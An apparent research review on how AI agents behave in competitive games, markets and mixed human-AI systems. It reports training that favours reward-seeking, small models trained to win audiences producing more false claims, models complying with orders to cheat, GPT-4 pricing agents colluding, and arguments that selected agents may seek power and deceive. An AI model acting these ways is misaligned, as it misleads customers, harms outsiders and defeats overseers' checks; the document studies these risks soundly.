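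Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is older and weaker than the seven models in the main comparison, which probably keep track of a race much better. But nobody gave those seven the same test, so their rates of unsafe play don't establish that they weighed the danger. The label "Safe" is a particular worry with models trained to be safe. Claude Sonnet 5 might have chosen Safe partly because of the word, just as students cooperated more when a game was called the Community Game.

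### Fisheries, markets and nuclear crises

A tendency that appears in one game is a disposition only if it also appears in others. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) connects how models play several games with how well they perform as teams on scientific work. One of these games is a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. Whatever they leave triples in value and is divided equally among them. If nobody takes anything, each player gets 30, and if everyone takes 10, each gets only 10. But each unit a player takes adds 1 to their total and reduces their share of the pool by only 0.3, so a player who cares only about their own total should take the full 10 whatever the others do.

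*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language models managed a shared fishery, pasture or polluted area over many rounds. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. In later work, agents that explicitly considered the future did better.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that, in experiments from 2025 and 2026, better reasoning did not reliably lead language models to cooperate, and capable models could fail to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. The first result makes sense because, in the game with the pool of 100, a player who reasons well about a single round and cares only about its own total will see that taking 10 gives it the most. Reasoning helps a group only if its members care about the group or expect to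 meet again.

Cooperation between models isn't always good for everyone else either. The same tendency that would end an arms race could lead competing sellers to raise prices. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested models in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus two firms' total output and production is free. In equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both cut output to 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, at their customers' expense. The models tended to cooperate when they could, though this depended on the model and the prompt.

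Researchers have also put models in charge of simulated nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by frontier models in nuclear crises. Such reasoning does not in itself make them safer, since reasoning and cooperation were only loosely related in the resource games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, which is useful because a model that escalates during a crisis might still accept a treaty beforehand. A prompt that casts a model as a national leader also gives it a persona. The executive's persona in the race game is a reason to test several versions of the leader before concluding that a model is warlike.

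### How training makes a trait more common

Three main influences shape an AI agent's dispositions, in this order: the human text the model first learned from, further training by its developer, and the prompt.

Training on human text gives language models recognisably human habits. In 2023 Gati Aher and colleagues used language models to repeat four experiments originally done on people, and the results were broadly similar in three of them. In later experiments with simulated markets, models also reproduced the general pattern of human behaviour, but their strategies varied less than people's.

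Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more common. This resembles the selection of firms, but turnover is very fast and what survives is copied into every later version of the model, two conditions that are easy to meet here but often fail among large companies. The starting point matters too, because a trait has to appear before a grader can reward it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post connected with the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training amplifies traits that the model already had.

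In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. If a developer finds that its model has become more deceptive or competitive, a method like this could help identify which part of the training was responsible, so that the developer can change that part instead of only penalizing the behavior.

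A trait can spread without anyone intending it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. To see why, suppose 1% of a model's attempts at one kind of task use a good habit that works only there, and 0.1% use reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Each round of training doubles the odds of any behaviour that worked, relative to the model's usual behaviour. After twelve rounds on that one kind of task, the habit accounts for 89% of attempts and reward-seeking for 9%. If the twelve rounds instead cover twelve kinds of task, each with its own habit, the odds of each habit double only once, while the odds of reward-seeking double twelve times and it reaches 80% of attempts.

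Real training may not work this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated a test designed by Apollo and OpenAI researchers. The test teaches versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader and another authority prefer different things, then checks which one each version tries to please. The original researchers found that reinforcement learning moved a model towards pleasing its grader. vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so it is too early to say how common the effect is.

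A model can seek reward without wanting to beat a rival, but if the grader gives high scores for winning, the model will try to win. It will probably also try to win in ways the grader does not detect.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

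With the second version, each trained model beat its untrained counterpart in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the task. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after this training, as judged by another model, GPT-4o.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
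| False information in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False information in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, the largest of which is 189%, for false information in Qwen's posts, but most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Nine of the ten measures got worse, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was false information in Llama's posts, which became less common. In one case a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

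The experiment doesn't show that competition between companies caused the change. The losing message came from the same model as the winning one, and a monopolist who trained a model to please customers might get the same exaggerations. The experiment is more like the emissions tests, in which garages gained by giving drivers what they wanted. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win a sale but never lose one. Customers who could check the product description, or return the watch case, might have taught the models to be more accurate.

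Selection continues after training, because customers keep some agents and drop others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models copies of one agent that each choose between doing their task and serving a second objective. In each period, humans reward one of the two actions, and copies that took the other disappear. Suppose humans reward the task 75% of the time. If every copy always does the task, the population dies out the first time humans reward the second objective, so it has a 6% chance of surviving ten periods. In the simplest case, a population grows fastest in the long run when three-quarters of its copies do the task and the rest serve the second objective. Selection by customers therefore does not necessarily favor the most single-minded agent, provided that customers sometimes punish single-mindedness.

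### Who sets a model's dispositions?

A model has dispositions in the sense of lasting tendencies. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano held back and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite raced, and other copies of each model would probably have done the same under the same prompt. It is harder to establish whether a model also wants to win, and the race game can't show that.

The biggest difference from the human case is that someone else can easily change the tendency. A company that wanted more aggressive salespeople would have to recruit them or promote them over several years. If it uses AI agents, it can switch to a more aggressive model, train one on past sales, or take a minute to add a sentence to the prompt. A disposition is therefore better attributed to a model together with its prompt than to the model alone. GPT-5.4-nano differed more between a cautious persona and a daring one than most people differ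 from each other.

Dispositions are harder to separate from institutional incentives when the competitors are language models. If investors reward fast growth, and a manager responds by telling the company's AI agents that rivals must lose, the agents' hostility is a disposition produced by an incentive. Replacing the model would accomplish little if the manager gave the new one the same instruction.

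The company that deploys a model does not fully control it. The same range of personas shifted GPT-5-nano's behavior by about 50 points and GPT-5.4-nano's by 98, so developers' training choices affect how strongly a model responds to instructions. Instructions can also fail, as they did when El and Zou's models were told to be truthful but had been rewarded in training for something else.

The same control could also slow a race. When GPT-5.4-nano was in the lead, a cautious persona cut its unsafe play from 84% to 3%, a larger change than any treatment produced in people playing the two-player game. Every company could add such a sentence to its prompts with almost no effort, but each might gain by deleting its own if the others kept theirs.

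## Systems of people and AI agents together

A mixed system is a group or market in which people and AI agents both make decisions. A town's petrol market becomes one when a station owner who used to set her own prices gives the job to an AI agent. Before, she watched the price across the road, chose her own and listened to customers who thought it was too high. She still sets the goal, but the agent detects the rival's price within minutes and chooses the response. She may never learn why a price went up, and she can tell an angry customer that the computer did it. Some of these changes make people race harder, and others hold them back.

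### Vague goals and obedient agents

People who would not give a dishonest order may still set a goal that leads to dishonesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with 597 participants, who earned one cent for each point they reported over ten private die rolls. An honest person would make about 35 cents, and someone who always claimed a six would make 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

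| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing the machine a rule for each number | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

A person who uses written rules to make a machine lie about a die roll has to tell it to report, say, a one as a six, but they can avoid spelling out the lie by turning a dial towards profit instead. Similarly, a director can tell a company's AI agents to launch before a rival without mentioning skipping a safety test.

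Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and machine agents responded to written instructions. When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. In a second game, about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two games, even though obeying earned them more.

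Human reluctance can stop reckless orders even if nobody designed it as a safeguard. If an order has to pass through three people who each have a 40% chance of obeying, it gets through 6% of the time, compared with 86% for three AI agents who each have a 95% chance of obeying.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may behave differently. Forbidding the models to misreport the rolls worked best when the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions, and general reminders about honesty had less effect. But a company that wants to win has little reason to add such a prohibition to its agents' instructions.

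Obedience can also support restraint. Both people and machines nearly always complied when the instructions asked for honesty. The Japanese officers who resented the naval treaty helped end it, whereas obedient agents would have kept to it for as long as their government wanted. With obedient agents, the outcome depends more on the few people who give the orders.

### Committing to a plan

People sometimes choose agents that are more cooperative than one might expect. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave each member of a six-person group 40 units. In each of ten rounds, members could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account reached 120 units, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all. Members who contributed equally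 to reach 120 would each keep 20 units, while if nobody contributed, each could expect to keep 4 on average.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person instead picked one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when each person customised a program, 7 of 8 did. The samples are small, and even with the two kinds of delegation combined, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

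Any improvement probably came from people having to choose a program before the game and being unable to change it when someone else gave too little. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a form of commitment that limits emotional reactions. Most participants still said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A plan made in advance can also be imprecise. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a similar game with 460 people in groups of four (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). Delegates contributed in more rounds than people did. But when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, groups without delegates reached the target 91% of the time, and groups with delegates did significantly worse. A person who sees that the group is 3 units short can add 3,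 but a program will do so only if its owner planned for that situation.

An earlier modelling paper by the same team, *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, had favoured delegation because it found that carrying out a flawed plan perfectly works better than making mistakes in every round. The experiment suggests that people playing live also correct their mistakes. Language models can adjust during a game too, but much of the commitment disappears if their owners can rewrite the instructions halfway through.

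### Faster than people can supervise

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two copies of a textbook about flies on Amazon, each priced at more than $1 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The prices rose tenfold in ten days, to about $23.7 million, before anyone stepped in. Each increase was larger than the one before, as in Richardson's runaway arms race.

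Fast reactions can also stop a race. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn 5 during a one-day price war. The undercutter gains 6 a day before the response and loses 5 in the price war, so undercutting pays only if the rival takes more than 20 hours to respond. It pays slightly if the rival's owner checks prices every 24 hours, but if the rival uses software that responds in five minutes, the undercutter gains only 0.02 before losing 5.

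Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs setting prices for two competing firms can learn to keep those prices above the competitive level. Each program estimated how profitable each price would be, given the last prices both firms had charged. It updated the estimate after each result and sometimes tried a random price. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that two firms could make by acting as a monopoly instead of competing.

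When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The other program's response made the initial cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, the extra profit fell to about 16% of the maximum possible, so the high prices depended on the threat of later punishment. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, too many for most real firms.

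Language models don't have this limitation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further with instructions that repeated the importance of profit than with instructions that mentioned that a lower price sells more. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, those agents charged more. The newer GPT-5.2 also set prices above the competitive level.

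*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not say whether they used it, so the researchers inferred its use from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. About a fifth of stations showed such changes. The researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software to separate its effect from other differences between stations.

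Two of the researchers summarise the results in a separate article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Adopting the pricing software raised a station's margin by about 15%, but stations without a local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. A single station without the software apparently kept prices competitive.

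The stations may not have learned this separately. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier's software was widely adopted in Germany, but Clark and Ershov say the data do not show which software each station used. If neighbouring stations used the same product, its designers' choices may explain part of the rise.

Drivers paid more because of this restraint, but in an arms build-up the same restraint would help everyone. It works for petrol because each station can see the others' prices and quickly win back lost customers. Players can't respond this way to the hidden racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the fastest player wins outright, as in the stock exchange races, reaction speed becomes another thing to race over.

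### When nobody gave the order

No one told Fish and colleagues' agents to keep prices high together, so it is unclear who is to blame. Proving collusion under competition law mostly depends on evidence that rivals communicated, and these agents sent each other only prices. Daniel Glad, an American competition official, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but his warning does not establish who is legally liable.

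People use delegates to avoid blame. In an experiment that Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, people who could share money through a human delegate tended to pick delegates who gave little away, and they shared less than people who decided for themselves. In another experiment, where others could punish an unfair split, delegation did not make the splits less fair, partly because delegates who might be punished chose fairly. An AI agent has no wages to lose, so this protection disappears unless its owner is liable.

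People may also blame agents for failures the agents did not cause. Fernández Domingos and colleagues grouped people with programs taken from successful groups, and 11 of the 16 mixed groups reached the target, about the same share as all-human groups. In the five that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had given more, but the programs had given slightly more. A manager who wrongly blames the agents for a failed agreement has no reason to change the goal the agents were given.

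### Many copies of one disposition

A company can use one model for thousands of decisions, and its competitors may use the same one. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a firm can use automated bargaining with suppliers it could never afford to negotiate with one by one, so both the gains and the systematic errors spread across many deals.

Suppose ten companies face a new opportunity to race, and each has a human adviser with a 10% chance of recommending it. If the advisers decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one recommends racing, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that six or more do. Now suppose all ten companies take advice from copies of one AI model instead, and that model has a 10% chance of being the kind that recommends racing here. Then there is a 10% chance that all ten copies recommend racing and a 90% chance that none does.

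When companies use copies of the same AI model, a race becomes much less likely if one reckless company is enough to set off the others, as in Polborn's model. But a disaster that requires six reckless companies becomes hundreds of times more likely. A regulator therefore needs to know both how cautious a model is and how many companies use it.

Copies of the same model may act differently if their instructions differ. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites evidence that results still vary considerably depending on who delegates. But *Humans Are More Diverse* found that giving a model arithmetic that had been checked could change its later moves under the same rules. A small software update could therefore change the behavior of thousands of agents at once.

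### How people treat the agents

An agreement in a mixed system also depends on how people respond to an AI partner. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, which any two members could agree to divide. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. Telling the others that the AI was acting for a person made little difference.

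*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found no such penalty when three people and one bot contributed to a shared fund. The amount the group gave predicted cooperation, but the bot's label did not. Players saw only anonymous totals, so unlike people in the bargaining game, they could not single out the AI.

Conversation can greatly increase cooperation between people and AI agents. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In repeated-game theory, a player should cooperate if they are at least 27% confident that the AI will cooperate until someone defects. Without talking, people cooperated only 49% of the time. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added almost nothing more.

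When cooperation broke down, a person had almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated at the start and then did what it said it would, which may be why one chat was enough. An agent instructed to win by any means might instead use the chat to mislead people.

People don't always accept useful help from an AI agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, comment on their offers or trade for them. Groups gained significantly more only when the AI could trade for them, because people often changed or ignored its suggestions. But 44% preferred the AI that gave advice, and only 19% preferred the one that traded for them. Human supervision therefore reduces the benefit of an agent that is good at finding deals that help everyone, but it could also stop an agent that is good at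 harming others.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to make agents worse over time. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will evolve because they vary, people copy the successful ones and some spread more than others. He predicts that companies and armies that give their agents more freedom will outcompete those that give them less. The agents that spread will tend to be those that gain power and deceive people when it helps them, even if nobody wants this. Agents in use are also replaced quickly and copied easily, which are the conditions that make selection strong in training.

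But selection favours the traits people reward when they choose agents. Centuries of breeding by farmers, for example, have made cattle more docile. In an additional study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see agents' past reports of die rolls preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. In the game with the shared account, a model based on human play overestimated how often people would pick the program that never contributed. A dishonest report earned the agent's owner money at the researchers' expense, while a selfish program put its owner's savings at risk.

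Hendrycks's prediction is therefore most plausible when the harm falls on outsiders, or when owners can't see what their agents do. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, and recommends designing agents' motives carefully, limiting what agents can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

One reply is that people can build agents that keep agreements in ways people cannot. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this could work even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each player submits a program that can read the other's. One such program holds back if the other is identical to it and races otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 under the payoffs in the first Prisoner's Dilemma above. A player who submits anything different faces a rival that races, and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching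 programs, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium without any trust or later punishment.

This solution is harder to apply to real agents. Calvano and colleagues discuss a related argument by Bruno Salcedo that pricing algorithms will inevitably collude, but the argument holds only if each algorithm can decode the others while they stay unchanged. Nobody can yet predict a language model's behaviour by inspecting its billions of parameters, and an owner could show inspectors one agent and use another.

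A simpler approach is for each side to deposit money with a third party. If one side races, software pays its deposit to the rival. The threat of losing the deposit would deter racing just as the fine did in the earlier example, but only if the software can detect racing. Such a contract would be easy to write for a published price but much harder for secret research.

### Institutions that need people less

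AI agents that always keep their agreements could still leave people worse off. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

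Suppose a government is considering a policy that speeds up automation, reducing its revenue from taxes on wages by 10% and raising its revenue from taxes on AI companies by 10%. If wage taxes provide 80 of every 100 units of revenue and taxes on AI companies provide the other 20, the policy costs the government 6 units. If the shares are reversed, it gains 6 units. The same officials, caring only about revenue, would reject the policy in the first case and adopt it in the second.

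The employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI had some influence because their companies needed them. If agents did nearly all the research, a company could more easily ignore such a statement. But human influence does not always slow a race. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used the same influence to bring back Sam Altman as CEO.

Governments also serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do well in most democracies because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it became rich from oil, which gives a government income without much labour. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and many oil states that lacked them have stayed autocratic. Votes and property rights may protect people for a long time after their work is no longer needed, if the institutions are strong before the change and the people running them can't use AI to bypass them. The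 danger Kulveit and colleagues describe has mostly not happened yet, so historical comparisons like these are the main evidence on either side.

### When a mixed system races more, and when it races less

The table compares mixed systems with similar groups made up only of people. Each row assumes that everything else stays the same.

| | More racing | Less racing |
|---|---|---|
| What owners ask for | Victory, with others bearing the harm | A shared result that they also need |
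| Rivals' moves | Hidden, or decisive before anyone can respond | Visible, and easy to answer in time |
| Changing an agent's instructions | Owners can do it secretly at any time | Owners commit in advance and rivals can check |
| Blame for harm | Owners can pass it to the agent | Owners pay for it |
| Copies of one model | The model is reckless, and many must race to cause harm | The model is usually cautious, and one racer could set off the rest |

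These conditions can conflict. The German station owners presumably wanted as much profit as before, and the software weakened competition only where every station used it. There, visible prices and quick responses mattered more than what each owner wanted. An agent can't respond to a rival's hidden moves, however fast it is, so how hard it races then depends mainly on the goal its owner set and its prediction of what the rival will do.
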